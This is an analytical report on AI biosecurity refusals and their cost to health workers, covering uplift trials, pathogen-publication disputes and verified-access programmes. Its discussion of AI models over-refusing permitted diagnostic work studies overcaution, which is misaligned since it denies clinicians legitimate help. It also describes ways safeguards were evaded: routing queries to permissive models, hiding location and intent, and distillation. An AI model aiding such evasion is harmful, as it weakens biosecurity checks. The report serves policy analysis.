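This is positive only if *a* is greater than *W* / (*G* + *W*). If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right more than 83% of the time. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. The required accuracy might be this high for a question about whether a patient can safely leave isolation, because a wrong answer could start a new chain of infections. It is lower for a request to explain a term in a laboratory report, since a mistake there would usually do little damage.

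This is a good reason for a model to express doubt, cite its sources or tell the user to check with a reference laboratory. It is a much weaker reason for a biosecurity filter, which blocks answers based on how dangerous the subject looks, not how likely the model is to be wrong. Such a filter will block correct answers about Ebola and let through incorrect ones about malaria, so it protects patients from bad answers only by chance.

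Falling back to a weaker model can even make errors more likely, because that model is usually less accurate. A clinician who does not notice the switch might also trust the reply more than they should.

### Time, trust and the move to open-weight models

The chain above leaves out refused questions that workers answer another way. If each of the 400 such questions in the first example took an extra ten minutes of rewording, searching or asking around, the total would be about 67 hours. That time would be negligible across a large health system, but in one laboratory during an outbreak it would be more than a week of a technician's working time, when trained staff are hardest to find.

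Unpredictable refusals may do more damage than frequent ones. Constantinides and Quick describe Claude's safeguards as erratic. In the same week that Claude Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA, it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. A worker who knows that a model never discusses Ebola can keep a guideline or another model to hand, but planning is harder when the model answers on some days and refuses on others.

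Hidden changes are worse still. Famulare described the switch to Opus 4.8 as silent, so a user could have spent a session with the weaker model without realising it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for hidden safeguards in Fable 5 and had decided to make them visible. Those safeguards concerned requests about developing frontier AI, not biology, but a doctor who reads that a company has secretly limited its model may reasonably wonder whether a thin answer about a virus is the best the model can give.

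Workers who lose trust in the model may stop asking it questions, which makes the harm from false refusals harder to see. Suppose the health workers in the first example stop using the model for half of their questions. They would lose the answers to 4,750 questions that the model would not have refused, while the company's records would show false refusals falling from 500 to 250. A drop in refusals is therefore an improvement only if health workers are still using the model as much as before.

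Others switch to a different model. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers whose field sets off Claude's filter to keep a backup model for tasks Claude refuses, and they found that open-weight models consistently answered their biology questions. Nobody seems to have measured how many health workers or laboratories have switched. The metagenomics test suggests that, for a laboratory with a good connection and someone who can set up the software, switching can be cheap and doesn't have to lead to worse answers.

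Open-weight models would be harder for a remote clinic to use. Constantinides and Quick reached the models online, through a service called OpenRouter, rather than running them on their own computers. The best open-weight models are generally far too large for an ordinary laptop, so a clinic that needs to work offline would have to use a smaller one, which would probably make more mistakes. A hosted version requires internet access, and the clinic has to trust another company with whatever its staff type about patients.

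The move also hurts the company that made the stricter model. It can no longer see these users' questions, which it would need to train its filter to distinguish an outbreak laboratory from a threat.

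## What misuse are the refusals meant to prevent, and how strong is the evidence?

AI companies worry both about novices who want to make a known weapon and about trained scientists, perhaps working for a government, who want to make a pathogen more dangerous or design a new one. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company at first aimed its safeguards mostly at novices and later broadened them. Most published experiments, however, are still about novices.

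### The case for strict refusals

The main argument for strictness is the size of the possible harm. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a future pandemic could be worse. H5 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, and almost nobody is immune to it, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. The true death rate may be much lower, because mild cases go unnoticed, but a version that spread efficiently could still be catastrophic.

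If a pandemic would kill ten million people, and answering a certain kind of question raises the chance of one by one in a million each year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. That might well exceed the harm from false refusals. But if the increase is one in a billion, the expected toll is one death a century. Nobody has published evidence that could distinguish these two cases, so the calculation justifies taking the risk seriously but not any particular filter.

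The models also know a lot about biology. In April 2026, months before GPT-6.2 Astra's high virology score, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored almost every human expert on four of SecureBio's question sets. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that many test tasks no longer reveal much about new models. Recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

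Finally, dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Anthropic argues that a user who openly states a harmful aim is probably not very sophisticated. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's real purpose. A scientist in such a programme could honestly tell an AI model that the work was defensive.

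According to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, as cited by Anthropic, several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

All this makes caution reasonable, but it leaves open how much a model's answers would help someone make a weapon, since a person with excellent instructions can still fail at the lab work.

### Novices in a real laboratory

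Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that gene therapies use.

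The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This is less reassuring about the models of that summer than it first appears, because too few people succeeded to compare the groups. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed when they planned the trial, but far fewer did in both groups. The result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The team calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

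The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

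Participants found the models less useful than one might expect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can show things that text can't. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain anything or set anything up. They also did each task separately and did not have to combine them into one project. But they could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

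### Newer models and trained users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's records with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to find out where the AI group had gone wrong. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing materials, a step participants could work out on a computer.

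Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for that task, the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested the right items along with others. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

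So the models' bad advice may explain some of the failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% may be too high, though, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Correcting the advice in old conversations also gives weaker evidence than running the trial again would.

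AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the comparison is loose because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

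Together, these studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI could give a novice much of the knowledge needed for difficult biology, but only a little of the ability to carry it out. Researchers disagree about how long that gap will last. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong's trial partly supports this view, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But very few novices completed the whole sequence, even with a laboratory and free materials.

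Automation might eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some breakdowns. Turner notes that the work does not show novices could use such a system for anything dangerous.

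There is less evidence about trained users. Hong and colleagues note that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions, so a model might help them more than it helps a novice. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran trials with biologists for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Those with access to AI scored significantly higher on written plans than those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing experienced biologists' laboratory work with and without AI.

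The same reasoning applies to a hospital technician, who is also a trained user. If experts can get more out of a model than novices can, a technician loses more from a refusal than Hong's results might suggest. A trial with trained staff doing routine diagnostic work would help judge both the danger and the benefit, and it would be much safer to run than one about making viruses.

More evidence of this kind may come from Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia, who have received a Hewlett Foundation grant to study how well AI test scores predict real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

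### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's September threat report covers what some people tried to do with a model, rather than what people could do in an experiment. It describes five cases of possible misuse for biological weapons development. The company says that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

| Research | Possible legitimate value | What the biology filter did |
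|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya virus could spread better and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the original requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Ways to weaken a virus | Did not block the work |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for improving them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Mostly did not block the work |
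| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly described as medical | Mostly did not block the work |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that it did so partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims.

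Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* states as fact what Anthropic presents as a possibility. The article also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the case "an incredibly nuanced situation."

Anthropic had reasons for suspicion besides the topics. In all five cases, people bypassed its regional restrictions or hid what they were doing. The apparently civilian researchers behind the chikungunya proposal planned to do the work at a military institute. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

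These are warning signs, but most also have innocent explanations. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude might hide their location just to use it. Military institutes study natural diseases too, partly because soldiers catch them. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic says it banned the accounts because the users broke its regional rules. Some of those users may therefore have been doing legitimate research that could have led to a vaccine or a drug.

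The cases also show that a scientific credential is not enough to establish a safe purpose. These users apparently had the training and institutional backing that a company would look for to confirm that someone was a scientist. A job at a real laboratory makes a request for virology help more plausible, but it also means that the person may be able to act on the answer. Any system of verified access therefore has to consider the project and the institution as well as the person.

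According to the report, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential. The share of worrying work is presumably much smaller among all the biologists, doctors and technicians who use Claude, since Anthropic had picked out this group as a concern.

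All of this comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the conversations. Anthropic also runs a trusted access programme, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should offer powerful biology models through such programmes. But the report includes unflattering details. Anthropic's filter let through much of the work in three of the five cases, and Claude later helped edit the chikungunya project's research papers. Anthropic also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from the use of Claude.

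The most important point for frontline health workers is that none of the five scientists' cases is about recognising a disease, protecting staff or interpreting a diagnostic test. The scientists were studying how to change viruses or improve toxins, or which genes let a virus escape the immune system. The toxin researcher worked on a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus, but a filter on the disease's name would also have stopped clinicians. The report is good evidence for careful checks on research that alters pathogens, but very little evidence for blocking a technician's other questions.

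### Do refusals help if other models will answer?

A common objection to strict filters is that a determined user can go to a more permissive model. In the chikungunya case, for example, the scientists reached Claude through another company's platform, and the platform's developer changed it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the developer returned within days.

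Zhang and colleagues also found that almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. The study used 2025 models that predate Anthropic's broad biology filters, so the figure would probably be lower for the strictest models now. But it shows that a model can have a refusal policy that hardly hinders its users.

The first reply to the objection is that some models are more helpful than others. In the bird flu case, the filters on Anthropic's better models left the researcher with its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these helped mostly with clerical work, data analysis and study planning, and gave much less uplift than its stronger models would have. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, but the estimate is plausible because older models are usually worse at hard scientific problems.

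How much a refusal by the strongest model reduces misuse depends on how much more that model would help an attacker than the best alternative. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with textbooks, 2% with a permissive model and 4% with the most capable model. If the most capable model refuses, the attacker can still use the permissive one, so the refusal lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. If permissive models improve until they would give the attacker a 3.5% chance, the same refusal lowers it by only half a point. A refusal can therefore be worthwhile now and nearly useless later, even if the filter works perfectly throughout.

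One reason to expect the gap to narrow is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that several companies have done this with Claude on a large scale and without permission. Distillation does not carry over the stronger model's safeguards, and Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied conversations contain little biology. A filter on biology questions would therefore do little to stop this kind of copying.

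But developers may release fewer models openly. In a spring review, NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests that the Chinese company Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases, but describes open-source biological AI in general as still active. If the strongest new models stay closed, refusals will stay useful for longer.

The second reply is that a refusal is only one barrier among several. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check customers' identities. Laboratories have biosafety staff and colleagues who may notice unusual work, and some countries restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. Although Hong's participants faced almost none of these obstacles, about 94% of them failed to complete the core tasks.

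Barriers can be worth having even if each is weak. If an attacker has to get past four barriers, and each stops half of all attempts, 6.25% of attempts succeed. Removing one barrier doubles that to 12.5%. This assumes the barriers work independently, and often they don't. For example, a government laboratory may already have the pathogen, the equipment and permission to use them, which removes several barriers at once.

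ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that similarly distinguishes lone attackers from states and proposes nine layers of defence to cover both. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly cannot stop a state, which other countries have to deter instead. This weakens the case for relying on refusals against the state-linked research that Anthropic found. Refusals may slow such a programme by denying it the best model, but its scientists are trained and have other ways to get help.

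The other barriers have gaps too. In the *Scientific American* article *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, Pappas reports that research on AI-designed biology is moving faster than the rules that govern it. That is a reason to strengthen DNA screening and laboratory oversight, and it may justify stricter refusals for virus design in the meantime. These other barriers also suit health workers better, because a check on DNA orders does not hinder a nurse asking about isolation or a technician asking how to make a sample safe.

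Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the model is refusing to do. The most capable model may be much better than any alternative at helping someone design a virus, so its refusal could prevent some misuse. Refusing to repeat public guidance prevents almost none, because people can find it elsewhere.

Permissive models also make a refusal less of a problem for honest users, who can switch as easily as anyone else if they have the time. Someone planning an attack over several months has time to try one model after another, but a technician with a patient's sample on the bench usually doesn't.

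## What happened when pathogen information was restricted before AI?

Scientists and governments argued about who should see dangerous biological information long before AI companies had to. They withheld details of bird flu research in 2011 and of a botulinum toxin in 2013. In Liberia, by contrast, a paper reporting signs of Ebola in the country had been public since 1982, but health officials there did not know about it.

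### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

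The official statements from the dispute appear in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This advice was not binding. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The journal editors would consider cutting details from the papers only if such a system existed, according to NSABB's draft report *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012).

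In February 2012, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some from countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security. They preferred full publication on public health grounds, because laboratories could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses.

They also looked for a practical way to share the details selectively and could not find one. Someone would have to decide who qualified, run the system, get the details securely to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential afterwards. Some participants added that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health agencies needed the findings.

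Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious-disease institute, attended the meeting but did not support full publication, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright took the other side, and pointed out in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that many flu researchers had already seen the papers, so restricting them would achieve little.

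The NSABB met again in March to consider revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries prepare for a pandemic. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still enable misuse, and doubted that existing surveillance systems could make much use of the findings.

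The board had also learned that the promised sharing system did not exist. In GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), board member Michael Imperiale said officials had told the board that "legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing with some people and not others. That left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Imperiale called this a major factor in the reversal, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). But the board also had new evidence, so it might have changed its mind even with a sharing system in place.

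Export controls were one of the legal obstacles. These laws restrict sending weapons-related technology abroad, and they can apply to information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt if scientists share it openly. The two teams lost that exemption when they agreed to limit access to their results, so they could not legally share the details abroad without a licence, even though the limits were meant to allow careful sharing. Even the board's foreign experts could not read the revised papers for its March meeting until US and Dutch licences were in place, and they had to hand back their copies.

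The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export permit before sending the paper to *Science*. It granted one in April 2012, but Fouchier went to court over whether the law applied. A Dutch court rejected his argument that the work was exempt as basic research (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). An appeal court dismissed the case in 2015 without settling that question, because Fouchier already had the permit.

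The journals published the papers in May and June 2012, about six months after the board first advised against full publication. It is hard to tell whether the delay did any harm, because the main benefit of the findings was to help people prepare for a pandemic that might never come, and the six dissenters had doubted even that benefit.

That November, the board reported that there was still no way to share such findings only with people who needed them. Enemark later proposed a special export permit that would let scientists send findings to a list of named recipients. Since then, US policy has concentrated on an earlier stage. The rules reviewed in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) mostly govern which risky experiments the government may fund. The 2013 rules for bird flu even limited funding to experiments whose results scientists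 expected to share broadly.

The NSABB recommended its restriction on the understanding that someone would build a way to give legitimate users access, but nobody did. The lesson for AI companies is to have such a system working before a restriction begins.

### The botulinum toxin

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a botulinum toxin they had found in a sample from a sick baby. They called it type H, the first new type in about 40 years. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and in their tests none of the existing antitoxins, the medicines that neutralise it, worked against the new type. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* usually requires authors to put genetic sequences in a public database. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the editors made an exception and planned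 to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

The editors wrote that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. Korch (2014) replied in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, a letter from the US health department, that the government had neither reviewed the papers nor recommended withholding anything. The California department also admitted it had been wrong to tell reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014).

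Federal officials had been asking for more access. They wanted the strain of bacteria that made the toxin so they could test whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks California for the strain |
| May 2012 | Officials from several federal agencies ask for it at a meeting |
| October 2013 | The journal publishes the discovery without the sequence |
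| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | The CDC's finding that the stockpiled antitoxin works becomes public, and government scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The journal publishes the full test results |

NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the "new" toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and that the antitoxin doctors already used for botulism protected mice against it. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's tests, told CIDRAP in 2015 that the California team might have got a different result because it used an older military antitoxin that had lost some of its strength, though this was a guess.

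The CDC waited at least two years for the strain and then took less than a year to find that the antitoxin worked. If it had received the strain when it first asked and worked at the same pace, it would have had that result before the journal published the discovery. The main reason for withholding the sequence would then have disappeared.

Withholding therefore seems to have caused most of the delay, but the journal's decision to omit the sequence was probably not the main cause. The CDC had been waiting for the strain long before that decision, and the editors said they had expected the scientists to share both the strain and the data with reputable researchers. Keeping the strain from the CDC could have done very little for security, since the agency was already trusted with other dangerous pathogens.

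The missing sequence held up work at other laboratories. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, told NPR that even part of it would have improved diagnostic tests worldwide, and that without it laboratories could not identify patients poisoned by this toxin. In a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) questioned whether the toxin was a new type. Outsiders could not check this without the strain or sequence.

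There was a reasonable case for some secrecy. One of the journal's reviewers opposed publishing the paper without the sequence but agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, and suggested delaying the whole paper for a year or two. The California department said it rarely dealt with such discoveries and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. Keim, the former NSABB chair, thought the journal was right to warn people about the toxin while leaving out the sensitive details. But he also argued that California could have shared the sequence with other researchers under confidentiality agreements, perhaps through a neutral third party or with a date after which the sequence had to become public.

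The scientists withheld the sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked, and other laboratories then had to wait years for what they needed to test that belief. Anyone who restricts information because it seems dangerous should quickly let independent experts check whether it is. An AI company could do this by letting outside specialists examine samples of the questions its filters block, including those it is confident it was right to block.

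### The Ebola paper

In 2015, as the West African Ebola epidemic was ending in Liberia, a team drafting the country's recovery plan searched the scientific literature and found a 1982 paper by German researchers. The researchers had tested blood from 433 Liberians and found Ebola antibodies in 26, which suggested past infection. They warned that staff in Liberian health centres might see active cases and should be ready to prevent outbreaks inside hospitals.

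Bernice Dahn and Vera Mussah of Liberia's health ministry and Cameron Nutt of the charity Partners in Health described the discovery in a *New York Times* article, which the website Almendron reproduces. As far as they knew, no senior official then at the ministry and no top official at the international organisations helping Liberia had heard of the finding. Most authorities had believed that Ebola was new to the region. By then, the epidemic had killed more than 10,000 people in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

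The article mentions a paywall, which many readers took to be the main problem. Dahn, Mussah and Nutt wrote that downloading one of the papers on Ebola antibodies would cost a Liberian doctor $45, about half a week's pay. Mounce found the 1982 paper on sale for $31.50 plus tax (*Crucially overlooked Ebola research article is paywalled at... Elsevier*, 2015). The abstract of *Knowledge sharing in global health research* (2017) suggests that restricted access may have kept the warning from public health workers.

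But according to Ithaka S+R's *The Vital Need to Link Discovery and Access*, at least some of the papers should have been free in Liberia through Research4Life, a programme that gives poorer countries free or cheap access to journals. It is unclear whether the relevant Liberian institutions had registered. Even if they had, someone would have needed to know that the paper existed, and Mounce's team, which specialised in searching scientific papers, struggled to find it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2015) points out that a researcher who starts with an ordinary search engine may not find the free version.

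Organisations that could easily have paid for the paper also missed its warning. The Pasteur Institute had published the journal that carried the paper, and its laboratory confirmed the first Ebola cases in Guinea in 2014. Yet that April the Institute reported that scientists had not considered Ebola endemic in the region. This suggests that the paper's obscurity mattered more than its price. No Liberian co-wrote it or three similar papers from 1986, so there was no local scientist who might have remembered the results and told the ministry.

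The paper's potential effect is also easy to overstate. CIDRAP's *1982 study suggested Ebola was in Liberia then* notes that the researchers had some doubt about whether their test was specific to Ebola. A health ministry that had read the paper would still have needed trained staff, working laboratories and supplies. Liberia's public health laboratories were not working when the epidemic began, and some clinics ran out of gloves. Dahn, Mussah and Nutt argue only that the outcome might have been different if the findings had led to long-term training and better care.

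Publishing information does not guarantee that the people who need it will find it. This complicates a common defence of AI refusals, that a refused user can look up the answer elsewhere. In the 2026 outbreak, the limits of the standard Ebola test were also public, but that did not help a technician in Bunia who had not come across them. A would-be attacker may also struggle to find scattered information, so a model that gathers it could help both health workers and attackers.

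### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company that offers verified access has to answer much the same questions as the WHO meeting in Geneva, including who qualifies and who decides. In the botulinum case, even the CDC, an obviously legitimate requester, had to wait at least two years to get a bacterial strain from a health department in its own country. An American AI company would find a district laboratory in the DRC much harder to recognise than the CDC.

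Flu researchers could wait six months for a paper without any obvious harm, but a technician on a night shift may need an answer within the hour. Even a review process that is fast for a scientific journal would be too slow to help the technician.

Restrictions can also harm people who have little say in them. The NSABB recognised that its first recommendation could keep useful information from countries where bird flu was circulating, and that those countries might see the United States as withholding it. Enemark adds that this could have weakened an international agreement on sharing flu viruses. Similarly, a company in California may decide what a nurse in Ituri can ask its AI model. Governments can interrupt access too, as the United States did with its export controls on Fable 5.

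Unlike a paper, an AI model can answer questions and adapt its answers to the reader. If someone following a published method misunderstands a step or lacks a detail the paper left out, a model can help them find the mistake. This makes it more useful to a technician than a paper, but it may also give an attacker more uplift. A journal's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that a model should give unlimited help with the same work.

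A model's answers are also private. When a journal redacts a paper, everyone can see that something is missing, and other scientists can write to the authors or object in public, as Johnson did. Usually only the technician and the company could know that a filter blocked the technician's question, so nobody else can dispute the decision, and the technician may not know who to ask.

On the other hand, a company can keep controlling access to a model it hosts, whereas a journal cannot take back a method it has published. The company can loosen a filter for one hospital, monitor how staff there use the model and tighten the filter again if something goes wrong. It cannot retrieve answers the model has already given, but a mistake need not give everyone permanent access. Cautious experiments with wider access are therefore more reasonable for a hosted model than for a paper. This doesn't apply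 to open-weight models, which their makers cannot recall after release.

The NSABB's members spent months on two papers, questioned the scientists who wrote them, and still split 12 to 6 on one. A safety classifier, by contrast, has to classify each request almost immediately, with no information about who is asking. It will make mistakes that a panel of experts would not, so users need a quick way to challenge a refusal.

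The bird flu and botulinum disputes were about new discoveries that only a few laboratories could supply, whereas frontline health workers mostly need established knowledge. The disputes are therefore more relevant to whether a model should help someone alter a virus than to whether it should help a technician make a sample safe to test.

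## How does verified access work?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built something like the system that US officials promised for sharing the bird flu papers but never delivered. Approved users get either looser biology safeguards or a more capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter in June, but did not announce the first participants in its access programme for life scientists until September. Before then, only a small group of chosen partners had Mythos 5.

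### An application to OpenAI

If the district hospital wants its laboratory staff to get fuller answers from OpenAI's main models, it can apply to the Trusted Access for Biology Research programme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the application form and the contract terms. The technician cannot apply alone, because OpenAI approves organisations. Someone with authority to sign for the hospital has to complete the form, and OpenAI must be able to verify that person's identity, link to the hospital and authority to act for it.

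The hospital does not have to be an OpenAI customer to apply. An applicant without an account number can select "N/A", and OpenAI's standard services agreement applies unless the two sides have signed another contract. Users may not realise that they can apply without an existing account. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan complains that their university has no institutional account to set up access.

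The hospital then describes what its staff will use the model for, and approval covers only those activities. OpenAI requires a "biology research purpose" that fits the institution's mission, but its list of possible uses includes clinical and public-health work, diagnostics, biosafety and quality assurance, so a laboratory that tests patients and does no research would probably qualify. The hospital would be wise to describe its work broadly. If it mentions only malaria and tuberculosis, it may have to update its application when a patient arrives with suspected Ebola and staff need the model urgently.

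The most demanding of OpenAI's terms concern the hospital's own staff. The hospital must have misconduct policies, a way for staff to report problems, and basic controls against insiders who misuse their access, such as regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties (dividing sensitive jobs so that nobody controls the whole process). It must also name someone to oversee access and watch for insider threats, and notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse.

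A drug company probably has all this in place. In a laboratory with four staff, the technician may also be the biosafety officer and the only person who could oversee access, so separation of duties would be mostly a formality. The form's wording leaves some room for judgement, and OpenAI could accept simpler arrangements from a small hospital, but it does not explain on the form how it treats such cases.

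OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval, add conditions, or suspend access without a refund. The hospital agrees to cover the cost of other people's legal claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt, which might help a public hospital, but a small charity would have to take on the risk.

The form lists no programme fee, review time or expiry date. Access appears to continue until either side ends it, provided the hospital reports any important change to the information it gave OpenAI.

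OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help-centre article, describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, which request an application from their account representative. It is unclear whether this is a separate programme or an older description of the same one. Once an institution is approved, the models can give it more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weaponisation "or other acute risks" and monitors for abuse.

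A technician with this kind of access could reasonably expect help with inactivating a sample. But the article does not define acute risk, so the laboratory could not be sure how the system would respond to a detailed question about Ebola virus. The hospital would do well to ask OpenAI before relying on the model.

### The specialist models

OpenAI runs a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a preview for US business customers in April, followed on 11 September by access for eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure computing environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

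OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-Rosalind is more useful for research than for diagnosis. It beat GPT-5.4, a general model, on six of 11 tasks in a test of laboratory research skills, with the largest gain in designing DNA and enzymes for cloning. In another test, on predicting what unpublished RNA sequences would do, the best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of past human experts' scores. Taking the best of ten overstates how well the model usually performs, but the result helps explain why OpenAI restricts access to it. A genomics or vaccine team at the national institute in Kinshasa might find GPT-Rosalind useful, while a district technician would mostly be better served by an ordinary model that answers questions about samples.

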